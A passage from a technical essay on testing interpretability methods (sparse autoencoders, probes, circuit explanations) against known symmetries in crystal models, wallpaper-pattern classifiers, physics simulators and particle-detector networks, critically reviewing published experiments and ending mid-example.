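A crystal's space group is the set of movements that bring the crystal exactly back onto itself. It depends on how the atoms are arranged, whereas the rotational symmetry of a molecule's energy is a law of physics and holds for any arrangement. The space group determines which atoms in the crystal are interchangeable, so a single crystal can supply several atoms whose activations must be related in a known way.

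### Which atoms are equivalent

A crystal is a box of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in three directions. Each member of its space group moves a point x to Ox + t, where O is a rotation or reflection matrix, possibly the identity, and t is a shift. The group contains all shifts by whole cells, and may also contain glide reflections, which reflect the crystal and slide it by a fraction of a repeat, and screw rotations, which turn it about an axis and slide it along that axis.

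Two atoms are equivalent if an operation in the space group moves one onto the other. *CLOUD* (Xu, Zhu and Viswanathan, 2025) defines the site-symmetry group of a point as the operations that leave it in place, apart from shifts by whole cells. This group is the point's stabiliser, so the orbit-stabiliser rule gives the number of equivalent atoms in a cell, called the multiplicity. It is the number of operations in the space group divided by the number in the site-symmetry group, counting operations that differ only by whole-cell shifts as one. A Wyckoff position is a class of points with the same kind of site symmetry. Its name combines the multiplicity with a letter, as in 4d, and letters early in the alphabet mark the most symmetric positions.

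*Space Group Informed Transformer for Crystalline Materials Generation* (Cao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of calcite, CaCO₃, whose space group has 36 operations per cell.

| Atoms | Wyckoff position | Operations that leave each atom in place | Free coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 6a | 36/6 = 6 | None |
| Calcium | 6b | 36/6 = 6 | None |
| Oxygen | 18e | 36/18 = 2 | One |

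Without symmetry, describing these 30 atoms would take 96 numbers: three coordinates for each atom and six for the shape of the cell. In calcite, the space group and the Wyckoff positions fix all but three of these numbers, which are one oxygen coordinate and two cell lengths.

The carbon and calcium sites each have six symmetry operations, but the two sets differ. Calcium lies at a centre of inversion, so any pseudoscalar feature of a calcium atom must be zero. Carbon's operations are all rotations, so a pseudoscalar feature of a carbon atom can be nonzero.

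Wyckoff letters are a poor choice of label for probing this information because the same letter refers to different symmetries in different space groups. In *Wyckoff Transformer* (2025), a model that generates crystals did worse when it used letters instead of site symmetries. But site symmetry doesn't always identify a set of equivalent atoms. *Symmetry-Breaking De Novo Crystal Generation via Markovian Jump Diffusion* (2026) points out that several Wyckoff positions in one space group can share the same site-symmetry symbol.

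### Groups inside groups

A wallpaper pattern of type p6 looks the same after a 60-degree turn about certain points. Two such turns make a 120-degree turn, so p6 contains all the symmetries of p3, whose only rotations are by 120 and 240 degrees. Every wallpaper group contains p1, which consists of shifts alone.

Crystallographers label each pattern by its full symmetry group, so a pattern has only one label, but patterns with different labels can share symmetries. A direction that detects 120-degree rotations should be active for p3, p6 and three other groups, and a researcher who expected one direction per label would mistake this for a failure to distinguish the groups. Calling a p3 pattern p6 is also a smaller mistake than calling it p4, but ordinary accuracy counts both errors equally. Separate yes-or-no labels for each kind of symmetry operation, such as "has half turns", avoid both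 problems.

### EscherNet 101

In *EscherNet 101*, Funk and Liu (2023) trained a small convolutional network to sort images into the 17 wallpaper groups. A program made each image by repeating a patch of random grey noise according to the rules of one group, so images from the same group share symmetries but no particular shape. The program also equalised the average brightness of the groups.

The network had four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Funk and Liu trained it on up to 48,000 images per group and tested it on another 12,000 per group, shifting, rotating and scaling the images at random. Its accuracy was 98.9 percent with the full training set, above 90 percent with 75 images per group, and 16.2 percent with ten. Random guessing would give 5.9 percent.

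The network's mistakes mostly involved groups that share symmetries. After training on ten images per group, it most often confused pg with pgg. Both have glide reflections, but only pgg has half turns. After training on 100 images per group, it most often confused p3 with p6, of which only p6 has half turns. These two groups still had the lowest accuracy after full training. The network much more often mistook a group for a larger one that contains it than the reverse. Labeling a p3 pattern as p6, for example, attributes to it a half turn that it lacks.

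A network that detected each symmetry separately and was least reliable on half turns would confuse p3 with p6. But groups that share symmetries often share a lattice shape too. Both p3 and p6 repeat on a hexagonal lattice, so a network that recognised only the lattice would also confuse them.

#### Controls

Funk and Liu compared the network with classifiers that used simpler image features. The trained classifiers below all had 100 images per group.

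| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| EscherNet 101 | 93.6% |
| Ordinary image features | 26.1% |
| Fourier coefficients | 7.1% |
| Guessing | 5.9% |
| Comparing the image with transformed copies of itself (no training) | 96.4% |

The ordinary features, called SURF descriptors, summarise small distinctive spots in an image. The classifier counted how often each of 500 typical spots occurred. The same kind of classifier reached 72.5 percent accuracy on images that had not been randomly shifted, rotated or scaled. Local texture therefore reveals the group when the patterns line up, and the random transformations remove most of this shortcut.

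The Fourier control is much less informative. Fourier coefficients describe an image as a sum of waves, and Funk and Liu gave the classifier the real and imaginary parts of each coefficient. Shifting an image changes both parts even though the pattern stays the same, so random shifts made a low score almost inevitable. The absolute values of the coefficients hardly change under a shift, so they would have been a fairer test of whether a classifier can find the answer from periodicity alone.

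#### Did it learn symmetry?

The best evidence that the network responds to symmetry is Funk and Liu's experiment on p2 patterns, whose only rotations are half turns. They placed a grey square at the same spot in every cell, away from the centres of rotation. This removes the half turns but keeps the shifts, so the correct label changes from p2 to p1. A fairly small square was enough to change the network's output to p1. When the squares covered most of the image, the output was often p4 or p4m, which fits the fourfold symmetry of the squares. However, p1 might be the network's default output for any damaged pattern. Adding a second square in each cell, half a turn from the first, would test this, because the label should then remain p2.

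The network's errors at unfamiliar scales are evidence against a general grasp of symmetry. The training images showed four to eight repeats of the pattern. When Funk and Liu tested the network on images with two to eight repeats, accuracy fell to 62.6 percent. That range includes the familiar scales, so accuracy on the unfamiliar ones must have been lower. Two repeats in each direction are enough to determine the group, but the network labelled many of these patterns cmm or p6m whether or not they shared symmetries with those groups.

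Accuracy was 98.8 percent on reflected images, although Funk and Liu had not reflected images during training. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because the mirror image of a pattern made from random noise is another such pattern from the same group. The network had effectively trained on similar images.

The image generator also mattered. The network reached only 57.5 percent, instead of 93.6, when it was trained and tested on 100 images per group from an earlier generator. Funk and Liu do not explain this drop.

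They also examined each neuron by starting from a random image and repeatedly adjusting it to increase the neuron's activation. The images for neurons in early layers contained stripes in a single direction, while those for later layers contained stripes in several directions and at several scales. In the final layer, the images for p4, p4g and p4m had fourfold symmetry. This is a reasonable sanity check, but an accurate classifier's output neuron for p4 should respond strongly to fourfold patterns however the network computes its answer.

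In a second analysis, Funk and Liu mapped the parts of an image that most influenced the classification. The map's peaks were evenly spaced, one repeat apart, and they took this as evidence that the network had learned translation symmetry. This is weak evidence because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so a repeating image produces nearly repeating activations even with random weights. An untrained network would probably have shown the same spacing.

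EscherNet 101 seems to have learned to detect real symmetries at the scales it trained on, but not a rule that works at any scale. Nobody has shown how it detects them. It would make a good subject for testing circuit explanations, because a researcher can make pairs of images with a known difference. For example, averaging a p3 pattern with a copy of itself, turned by 180 degrees about one of its rotation centres, gives a p6 pattern. A latent or circuit that supposedly detects half turns should respond to the p6 pattern but not to the p3 pattern.

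### What researchers have inspected in crystal models

No published study appears to have scored an SAE or a circuit explanation against a crystal's space group or the site symmetries of its atoms. Researchers have examined the internals of models trained on crystals, but mostly to look for chemical information.

Cao and colleagues examined their own model, CrystalFormer, which generates a crystal one set of equivalent atoms at a time, choosing a Wyckoff position, an element and any free coordinates for each set. The model had learned similar vectors for elements in the same column of the periodic table, and the vectors for the lanthanides formed a cluster. They also counted how often the model placed each element at each Wyckoff position in one cubic space group. The counts closely matched those for real crystals, except that some hydrogen positions were missing.

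CrystalFormer cannot be used to test for learned symmetry, because it receives the space group as part of every input. A probe that read the group from its activations would show only that the network had kept it. CLOUD, the model of Xu and colleagues, also receives the symmetry as input. *CrysGNN* (2023) and *CEGANN* (2022) train networks directly on space-group labels, so probing those networks for the labels would be similarly circular.

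Petersen, Tirsgaard and colleagues (2026) come closest to a real test in *Atom-JEPA*. They trained a rotation-equivariant network without labels on about 1.7 million crystals to predict its own internal description of one part of a crystal from another part. They then averaged the final features over each crystal's atoms and, for each of 1,000 crystals, found the ten others with the most similar averages.

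| How the ten neighbours were chosen | Share with the same space group |
|---|---|
| Most similar network features | 69.7% |
| Most similar chemical composition | 14.4% |
| At random, with the same number of atoms | 12.4% |
| At random | 4.9% |

Only 0.05 percent of the neighbours chosen by network features had the same composition, so the features clearly contain information correlated with the space group. But the network may not represent symmetry itself. Many crystals, such as the perovskites, share one structure but contain different elements, and they often have the same space group because their atoms are arranged alike. A network that compared only distances and angles would also group them together, possibly even with random weights. Petersen and colleagues compared their results with those of an untrained network for molecules, but not for crystals.

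A space-group probe would need a strong baseline as well. The model in *CrystalFormer-CSP* (2025) predicts the space group from the chemical formula alone. Its first prediction is correct for 52.7 percent of test materials, and its top ten include the correct group for 90.7 percent. A probe with 50 percent accuracy on 230 classes would therefore look impressive, but that accuracy would not show that it uses information about the positions of the atoms.

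Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, asked whether different models learn the same features. They took four potentials, including versions of MACE and PET, and tried to predict each model's last-layer activations for an atom from another model's. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and predicting the average would give an error of roughly 1. The error averaged 0.66 with one linear map for all atoms and 0.37 with a separate map for each neighbourhood of similar atoms. Four MACE models trained on different datasets were more alike, with an average error of 0.31 for a single map.

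Symmetry equivalence between atoms is a better test of whether an interpretability method has found the right features than agreement between models, because it applies to each model separately. Agreement is a poor test because potentials that predict the same quantities can represent atoms quite differently.

### A test on four equivalent atoms

*Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (Parackal, Armiento and Trybel, 2026) uses the tungsten nitride W₂N₃ to check the energies that several potentials predict. The same crystal would suit a test of the potentials' activations. Its space group, Pnma, has eight operations per cell. The cell's 20 atoms form two sets of four equivalent tungsten atoms and three sets of four equivalent nitrogen atoms. Each set has 8/2 = 4 atoms because every atom lies on a mirror plane, so two of the eight operations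 leave it in place.

One of the tungsten sets contains four atoms, A, B, C and D. Three screw rotations, each a half turn combined with a shift, map A to B, C and D respectively. Each operation maps the crystal onto itself, so it only permutes the atoms. If the network is equivariant, the activations at B must therefore equal ρ(g) times those at A, where g is the operation that maps A to B. One run of the network gives the activations at all four atoms, so the input doesn't need to be rotated.

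The table shows what a correct description might contain, with invented activations. Positions are fractions of the cell's edges.

| Atom | Position | Half turn from A | Invariant latent | Directional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x, ¼, z) | None | 0.8 | (3, 0, 1) |
| B | (½ − x, ¾, ½ + z) | About the z axis | 0.8 | (−3, 0, 1) |
| C | (−x, ¾, −z) | About the y axis | 0.8 | (−3, 0, −1) |
| D | (½ + x, ¼, ½ − z) | About the x axis | 0.8 | (3, 0, −1) |

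An invariant latent must be equally active on all four atoms. The directional part must turn with the atoms, and its middle component must be zero because the mirror plane reverses it. Any pseudoscalar must also be zero.

Most SAE latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs several of them to describe an arrow. Suppose it has one latent for each of the directions +x, −x, +z and −z. The +x latent is active only on A and D. This is correct even though the atoms are equivalent, provided that the −x latent is equally active on B and C. The half turn about the z axis must swap these two latents and leave the +z and −z latents unchanged. A dictionary with a +x latent but no −x latent would fail the test.

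A latent that only detects tungsten passes the test automatically, but it is equally active on the other four tungsten atoms. The informative latents are constant within each set and differ between the two sets, so a researcher should compare the variation within sets with the variation between them. These differences may not appear if the network receives only nearby atoms, because the surroundings of two inequivalent atoms can be almost identical at short range. The researcher also has to examine the directional part atom by atom, because the four arrows add up to zero and would cancel out in an average over the cell, which is a common way to summarise a crystal.

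Parackal and colleagues' program could supply more test cases. It moves all four equivalent atoms together in ways that preserve the space group, producing a grid of structures for which the same predictions hold. Moving only atom A breaks the symmetry, so the latents can then differ. This control is the three-dimensional counterpart of the grey squares in the p2 patterns.

The researcher has to measure the raw activations first. The test covers only the crystal's own symmetry operations. In W₂N₃ these include half turns but no smaller rotations, so a network could pass the test and still respond wrongly to a 37-degree rotation.

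### When the test cannot fail

Chorna and colleagues compared four potentials. All except PET have rotational symmetry built in, so their invariant features are the same on all four atoms even before training. An SAE with random directions would therefore pass the invariant part of the test, because identical inputs give identical outputs.

*WallpaperNet* (Fedorov, Jablonka and colleagues, 2026) gives a recipe for building the symmetry of any of the 17 wallpaper groups into an architecture. *A Single Architecture for Representing Invariance Under Any Space Group* (2025) does the same for invariance under all 230 space groups, but leaves the analysis of what the network learns to future work. CrystalFormer has only one entry for each set of equivalent atoms, so it has no separate activations to compare across those atoms.

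The directional part of the test is still useful on a network with built-in equivariance. The network's vector features are guaranteed to transform correctly, but an ordinary SAE trained on them may not learn matching latents for +x and −x. For testing invariant latents, a network like PET is better, because its activations on equivalent atoms match only as closely as training has made them.

### Where the labels stop being exact

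A program usually assigns the space groups in a database from a list of atomic positions. It tries each possible operation and checks whether every atom lands on an atom of the same element. Measured or calculated positions are never exact, so the program has to allow small mismatches, up to a tolerance the user sets.

Suppose one atom lies 0.03 ångströms (three trillionths of a metre) from where a mirror plane would require it to be. The program reports the mirror if the tolerance is 0.1 ångströms, but reports a smaller group without it if the tolerance is 0.01. A network's activations would barely differ between this structure and the perfect one, even though the label can change, so some of a probe's apparent errors may only reflect the choice of tolerance. These errors would also look like a network's typical confusions, since both involve a group and a larger group that contains it.

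The problem is most obvious for P1, the space group with no symmetry beyond shifts by whole cells. Cao and colleagues note that P1 is rare among real crystals and that many of the reported cases may be misclassified. By contrast, *SymADiT* (2026) reports that models without built-in symmetry often generate crystals with only translational symmetry. Small errors in the atoms' positions are enough to cause this, even when the arrangement is nearly symmetric.

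Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by making each structure exactly symmetric before giving it to the network, as Parackal and colleagues do. The four-atom predictions then hold to within rounding error. For a probe on real data, it would be safer to keep only the crystals whose label stays the same over a wide range of tolerances.

Temperature is a more basic limit, because the atoms in a real crystal vibrate. A space group describes their average positions, and at any moment no two atoms have exactly the same surroundings. In a snapshot from a simulation of W₂N₃ at room temperature, an invariant latent should therefore take different values on A, B, C and D. Rotating the whole snapshot is still an exact test, because O(3) symmetry holds for any arrangement of atoms. The four atoms are equivalent only statistically, so the latent's average should be the same on all four over a long simulation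 in which the crystal keeps its structure.

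## Physical simulations and particle detectors

A simulation adds a law of motion, which determines how each state leads to the next. If the motion follows from an energy function, which excludes friction, then by Noether's theorem every continuous symmetry of the law implies a conserved quantity, a number that stays constant as the system moves. A law that is the same at all times conserves energy, one that is the same everywhere conserves momentum, and one that is the same in all directions conserves angular momentum. These quantities make good targets for probes because researchers can calculate them exactly from the simulated state.

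### The angular momentum of a planet

Suppose a planet of mass m orbits a fixed star in a plane, and its potential energy V depends only on its distance from the star. Turning the planet about the star by a tiny angle ε moves it from (x, y) to (x − εy, y + εx). This changes V by −ε(xF_y − yF_x), where F is the force on the planet. The distance stays the same, so V does too, and xF_y − yF_x must be zero. That expression is also the rate of change of the angular momentum

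L = m(xv_y − yv_x),

so L is constant. If the planet's closest distance is 1 and its speed there is 3, then at its farthest distance of 3 its speed must be 1. Kepler's second law describes the same fact, since a line from the star to the planet sweeps out area at the rate L/2m. *Constants of motion network revisited* (2025) recounts that Daniel Bernoulli and Leonhard Euler each arrived at the conservation of angular momentum by analysing Kepler's law.

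A probe for the angular momentum L must give the same value at every point of an orbit and after any rotation of the orbit. Its output must also change sign under mirror reflection, because L is a pseudoscalar in two dimensions. A probe that had learned distance times speed would give the right magnitude at the closest and farthest points but too large a magnitude in between, and its output would not change sign under reflection.

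Any function of conserved quantities is also conserved, so constancy alone does not identify a quantity. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (2026), an encoder trained to predict motion produced numbers that stayed nearly constant along each trajectory. For the median trajectory, they deviated from exactly conserved quantities by 2 to 12 percent of the observed motion. Finding out what the numbers represented still required comparing them with the energy and the starting phase.

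Some architectures also guarantee conservation. *Learning partially observed systems with neural Hamiltonian ordinary differential equations* (2026) proves that motion derived from any differentiable energy function H conserves H. Position q changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and momentum p at the rate −∂H/∂q, so the two contributions to the change in H cancel. A network that computes motion this way conserves the energy function it has learned, even if that function differs from the system's true energy.

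### Conserved quantities that a network does not use

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether networks use the conserved quantities that probes find in them. They fitted a linear probe to a hidden layer, replaced the activations' component along the probe's direction with its value from another state, and ran the network for one step. Their score, τ, is the correlation between the resulting change in a number read from the output and the difference in the conserved quantity between the two states.

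| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ for the next state | τ for an output that needs the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Planetary orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Spring or wave | Linear momentum | 0.98 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

A network that receives position and velocity can calculate the next state without computing L, so the low scores are plausible. Linear momentum is an exception because it is a weighted sum of the output velocities, so editing it changes the output by simple algebra. The scores in the last column mainly show that the edit works, because Liao and Cao trained a new output layer to report the quantity from the same activations, and that layer was almost certain to respond to the edit.

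Symmetry can also make τ zero when the network does use L. Suppose the number read from the output is the planet's next x coordinate. For an anticlockwise orbit, a larger L moves the planet further right when it is below the star and further left when it is above. These effects cancel over all positions, so τ is zero. Liao and Cao also report that the edit changed the prediction no more than an edit along a random direction. That answers the objection if they measured the size of the change and not just its correlation with L.

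Their score did predict how well models performed on unfamiliar data, which probe accuracy could not. Among models with perfect probes, the gap between the two τ values had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on that data.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that a test can also destroy the knowledge it is meant to detect. An earlier team had taken a network trained on orbits, continued training it on a new task, and concluded that it had not learned Newton's law of gravity. Internò and colleagues left the weights unchanged and recovered the inverse-square law with a linear probe. In the retrained network, the deeper layers had discarded the planet's changing speed and distance and relied on the constant masses.

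They also probed simulators of astrophysical gases for internal energy. Internal energy need not be conserved, but for the gas in one of their simulations it is exactly 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the volume. A formula fitted to the probe's predictions gave a factor of 1.48. On unfamiliar simulations, the predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values, compared with 0.32 for a linear probe on the raw inputs.

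The raw-input baseline was unfairly weak because it had separate weights for every location, while the probe on the network's activations used the same weights everywhere. Pressure is one of the inputs, so a baseline with shared weights could have learned the factor of 1.5 directly. The result therefore shows little more than that the network's activations still contained the pressure.

### How a simulation weakens the symmetry

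A computer moves the planet in small time steps. Euler's method, the simplest rule, updates the position using the old velocity and the velocity using the old acceleration. If the star's pull gives the planet an acceleration of k/r² at distance r, a step of length h multiplies the angular momentum L by 1 + h²k/r³. With about 630 steps per orbit, L grows by roughly 6 percent over the first orbit if the planet starts on a circular one.

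Euler's method treats all directions alike, so this simulation has exact rotational symmetry, but it does not conserve angular momentum, L. Noether's theorem assumes continuous motion and does not cover the simulation's discrete steps. Updating the velocity first and then using the new velocity to move the planet keeps L constant apart from rounding error. Because conservation depends on the update rule, a researcher should calculate the probe's target from each simulated state instead of assuming one value for the whole orbit.

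Fluid simulations usually divide space into cells, which breaks most rotational symmetries. On a square grid, for example, a simulated wave typically travels at a slightly different speed along the rows than along the diagonals. Walls and external forces break further symmetries.

| Two-dimensional simulation | Rotations and reflections that remain |
|---|---|
| Empty space without a grid | All |
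| Square grid or square box | The eight members of D4 |
| Square box with gravity pointing down | Identity, left-right reflection |
| Channel with flow from the left past a centred cylinder | Identity, top-bottom reflection |

A grid also preserves translation symmetry only for shifts by whole cells, and walls break even that. If a network trained on grid data doesn't respect a 37-degree rotation, it may have learned the simulation correctly, because the grid lacks that symmetry too.

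Schlesinger and colleagues simulated a vertical slice of fluid under gravity, with warm patches placed low and cold patches high, and trained networks to predict the fluid's state five steps later. They trained some of the networks on rotated examples as well, which raised the final layer's CKA on most of their tasks.

However, rotating the initial and final states of such a simulation by 90 degrees produces an example in which gravity points sideways. A network can predict both versions if it infers the direction of gravity from the arrangement of warm and cold patches. A higher CKA then shows that the network has learned from the rotated examples, but not that it has come closer to the law with fixed gravity. Giving the network the direction of gravity as an input, and rotating that direction along with the fluid, would restore the full symmetry.

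### Particle tracks in liquid argon

When a charged particle crosses a tank of liquid argon, a detector can record its path as a cloud of points in three dimensions. Rotating the cloud should not change which kind of particle left each point. This symmetry is not quite exact in a real recording, because the points lie on a grid.

PoLAr-MAE, the second network Domina and colleagues analysed, sorts the points into four classes: electron showers, tracks, Michel electrons (which come from decaying muons) and delta rays (electrons knocked loose by a passing particle). It has no built-in rotational symmetry and was trained on randomly rotated events. Domina and colleagues computed its character projections for 1,000 test events.

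| Place in the network | Irreps |
|---|---|
| Encoded positions | Mostly vectors |
| Groups of neighbouring points | A richer mixture, with a substantial share of order 2 |
| Transformer blocks | Mostly scalars, with higher orders weakening from block to block |
| Final classification layers | Non-scalar parts grow again |
| Class scores | Mostly scalars, with the clearest non-scalar part for delta rays |

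The pseudo irreps were weak, as in PET, and the pseudoscalar was almost absent. The class scores should be pure scalars, so their non-scalar parts are errors. These parts grow in the classification layers, which suggests where to correct the network. Domina and colleagues propose the same readout correction they used on PET but did not test it here.

In one event they examined closely, the equivariance error was largest at branching points and on stretches of track whose predicted class changed when they rotated the event. The link with class changes is partly automatic, because the predicted class cannot change unless the class probabilities do. It is more informative that these regions were mostly fine structures that the network already classified unreliably. As with PET's poor Raman spectra, the asymmetry may result from uncertainty rather than cause it.

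### An SAE on a fluid simulator

In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) studied MeshGraphNet, a network that predicts fluid flow on an irregular mesh. In their test case, fluid flows past a cylinder, which sheds vortices from alternating sides. Such networks often predict the right vortices at slightly the wrong time, so they tried to shift the timing by editing latents.

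They trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the 128 activations at each mesh point. They then looked for pairs of latents that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine. Rotating the values of such a pair moves the oscillation forwards or backwards in time. Time shifts act on a periodic flow as the group of rotations of a circle, and the pair carries a two-dimensional irrep of that group.

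The goal was to shift the predicted flow by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. Rotating pairs of SAE latents removed 26.1 percent of the squared error between the original prediction and the shifted one. The same procedure removed 16.0 percent with principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and 4.1 percent with raw activations. Multiplying individual latents by a constant or fixing their values made the error much larger.

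Hu and colleagues checked the latents against the known physics of the flow. The chosen pairs of latents oscillated at the vortex-shedding frequency, were active in the wake, and in one example were 89 degrees apart in phase. These checks are weaker than they seem, because the selection procedure required a phase difference near 90 degrees and favoured latents active in the wake. The steering result is better evidence that the SAE separates the oscillation from the rest of the flow. However, the team chose the settings and measured the results on the same trajectory, and the target was the network's own prediction shifted by eight frames.

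They did not test any spatial symmetry, although the flow has a useful one. If the cylinder is exactly in the middle of the channel, the mirror image of the steadily oscillating flow is the same flow half a cycle later. If mirroring the flow simply moves a latent's activation to the mirrored mesh points, the latent's average over the mesh repeats every half cycle, so it oscillates at twice the shedding frequency. The selected latents' averages oscillated at the shedding frequency itself, so each latent should instead have a mirror partner in the dictionary that lags half a cycle behind it. Searching for these partners would test the symmetry, provided that the mesh is symmetric and the network's activations preserve the reflection symmetry.

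### An SAE on a neutrino model

IceCube is a neutrino detector made of light sensors on long strings in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT, a transformer, summarises each event in 256 numbers, and an output layer predicts the neutrino's direction from them. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on these summaries and applied unusually strict tests to the latents.

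The search for candidate latents used one set of simulated events, and the tests used another. The tests also compared events matched for brightness, number of light pulses and true direction, so that a latent could not pass by tracking one of these instead. One latent detected bright events with little noise. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random event of this kind above a random event of any other kind, was 0.91, or 0.79 after matching, where chance is 0.5. Similar latents appeared in all four SAEs trained from different random starts, and passed every control in three of them.

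In a further check against known physics, adding noise pulses to the events lowered this latent's activation and raised that of a latent for noisy events, as expected. The final layer had no reliable latent for depth in the detector, but a latent in the second layer detected depth with an AUROC of 0.986. An SAE trained on one layer can therefore miss a feature that is clear in another.

The direction output hardly used the bright-event latent. Removing the latent raised the error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output, on the same summaries, to predict the first output's error. Removing the latent multiplied that predicted error by about 1.36. Whether a network uses a feature can therefore depend on which output the researcher examines.

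#### The sixfold pattern

IceCube's strings form a hexagonal pattern, so a turn of 60 degrees about the vertical leaves the layout roughly unchanged. In one exploratory check, the team measured how the average activation of 91 latents varied with the horizontal direction of the light in an event. It varied noticeably for 61 of them, with 52 having one preferred direction and 9 having two opposite ones. None had the six evenly spaced peaks that the team expected from the detector. The team suggests that the variation came from an uneven distribution of events in the sample.

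The absence of sixfold latents is not evidence against the SAE, because a latent that prefers a single direction is compatible with the hexagonal layout if the dictionary also contains five partners, each turned by a further 60 degrees. A latent must have a sixfold pattern, or not vary with direction at all, only if a 60-degree turn leaves it unchanged. A fairer test would look for sets of six latents, using events spread evenly over all directions. It would first have to measure how symmetric the raw activations are, since the real detector is only approximately symmetric and PolarBERT may not have learned the symmetry.

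### Orientation in images of gravitational lenses

An unfinished experiment from 2026 compared a probe with a causal test on a network whose encoder is exactly D4-equivariant. The network classifies images of gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of a foreground object bends light from behind it. The encoder feeds a fixed calculation that solves Poisson's equation, which relates mass to gravitational potential, and an ordinary image classifier processes the result. A second network was identical except that its encoder had no built-in symmetry. Both networks reached an AUROC of roughly 0.97.

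At one layer of the equivariant network, a probe was 47.9 percent accurate at identifying which D4 transformation had produced an image, compared with 14.3 percent by chance. Accuracy was similar in the other network, but exchanging activations between images changed that network's output 3.6 times as much. The experimenter suggests that solving Poisson's equation blurs the image, which removes the finer detail that could affect the classification but leaves a coarse pattern that still reveals the orientation.

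The network without built-in symmetry also had a reconstruction error 13 times as large, so the difference in causal effect may come from the quality of the encoder rather than its symmetry. The experimenter identifies this serious confound and plans to control for it with a comparison network whose error is within a factor of two of the symmetric network's. The two probes also received differently processed activations, which makes their accuracies hard to compare.

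Even without the confound, the probe and the causal test might not contradict each other, because the correct class of a lens does not depend on its orientation. If the exchanged activations differ only in orientation, an ideal network should give the same answer, even if a probe can easily read the orientation.

The causal test also could not locate anything within the final classifier. Swapping activations at six successive places there gave identical results to four decimal places. When each layer depends only on the one before it, replacing all of a layer's activations determines everything that follows, so the result is the same whichever layer is swapped.

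### Reading an unknown symmetry from a network

Krippendorf and Syvaeri (2020), in *Detecting Symmetries with Neural Networks*, worked in the opposite direction, trying to discover a symmetry from a network's activations. They checked the method against known symmetries, an early example of using them as ground truth.

In the simplest test, a network classified points in a plane by the value of V = −2.3r² + r⁴, where r is the distance from the origin. Points with V = −1 lie on two rings, with radii of about 0.76 and 1.31. Both rings had the same label, but the last hidden layer placed them in separate clusters. Each ring is an orbit of the rotation group, so the clusters matched the orbits.

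In a second step, Krippendorf and Syvaeri looked for the transformations that connect the points of an orbit. For neighbouring points p and p′, they fitted a matrix T such that p′ − p is proportional to Tp. They repeated this in different planes and counted the independent matrices to get the dimension of the symmetry group. They correctly found three for rotations in three dimensions and six for rotations in four dimensions. They also recovered a rotation from images of handwritten eights turned by random angles.

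The clusters are weaker evidence of learned symmetry than they look, because the two rings are already separate in the input plane and a network with random weights might also keep them apart. In a more complicated example, Krippendorf and Syvaeri found no such clusters in the raw inputs, but they did not report results for an untrained network. The second step fits the matrices to the inputs and does not examine the network. For the handwritten digits, it therefore tests only whether the method can find a rotation in a set of images.

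## What passing a symmetry test does and does not establish

The best case for symmetry tests rests on failure. If a method misdescribes a network whose correct description is partly known, researchers should not trust it on networks where they have nothing to check it against. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The domain has an exact symmetry, and the network's activations respect it.
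2. Any correct description of the network must therefore have certain properties, such as a partner latent for each rotated version of a feature.
3. The method's description lacks those properties.
4. Whatever caused the failure is also present in networks without a known answer.

### When a failure counts against a method

Researchers can check the first premise by measuring the raw activations. The second premise is less obvious, because a correct description may not need to be symmetric. Suppose a dictionary D reconstructs a layer's activations from a few latents at a time. If the layer is equivariant and the inputs are symmetric, rotating every input gives the same collection of activations. The rotated dictionary ρ(g)D therefore reconstructs that collection as well as D does, provided ρ preserves lengths. If there is only one best dictionary, the two must have the same entries, and a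 missing rotated partner is an error. But if several dictionaries are equally good, a missing partner may only mean that training happened to produce one of them.

For example, suppose an arrow can point anywhere in a plane, and an SAE describes it with 32 latent directions evenly spaced around the circle. The directions would describe the arrow equally well if we rotated the whole set by one degree. No finite set of directions stays the same under every rotation, so every ordinary SAE fails a version of the test that requires the set to stay the same.

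Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) regard this as normal in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. Evidence usually narrows the possibilities to a class of explanations that fit equally well, and they want researchers to specify that class before interpreting any one feature. An arbitrary choice within the class is still a problem if readers mistake the 32 directions for parts of the network.

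The last premise, that the cause of the failure is present elsewhere, is the one most likely to be false. Symmetric data contain exact ties, which are rare among the features of ordinary text. BatchTopK, for example, recovered almost none of the planted features when all of them were equally common. Similarly, principal component analysis picks arbitrary axes within a rotating plane because the plane's two directions have equal variance. To test whether ties caused a failure, one can break the symmetry slightly, for example by training on 60 percent upright bars and 40 percent horizontal ones. If the method then succeeds, its failure on the symmetric data is only weak evidence about how it will perform on language models.

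Other failures have nothing to do with symmetric data. Researchers misread the interventions that seemed to confirm the coset circuits, and they could misread interventions on a language model just as easily. Defenders of a method that fails a symmetry test therefore need to give a specific cause for the failure, not just say that language is different.

### A wrong explanation that passes every check

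Passing a symmetry test is much weaker evidence for an interpretability method than failing one is against it. The test compares the method's results on an input with its results on transformed copies of that input, so it misses any error that transforms in the same way as the correct answer.

Suppose a small network receives the brightness of the four corners of a square, each between 0 and 1, and reports whether any corner is lit. It adds the four values and answers yes if the sum is above ½. A researcher who has seen only black-and-white images proposes instead that the network finds the brightest corner and answers yes if that value is above ½.

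| Lit corners | Images in the orbit | Sum (true) | Brightest corner (proposed) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One | 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Two, adjacent | 4 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
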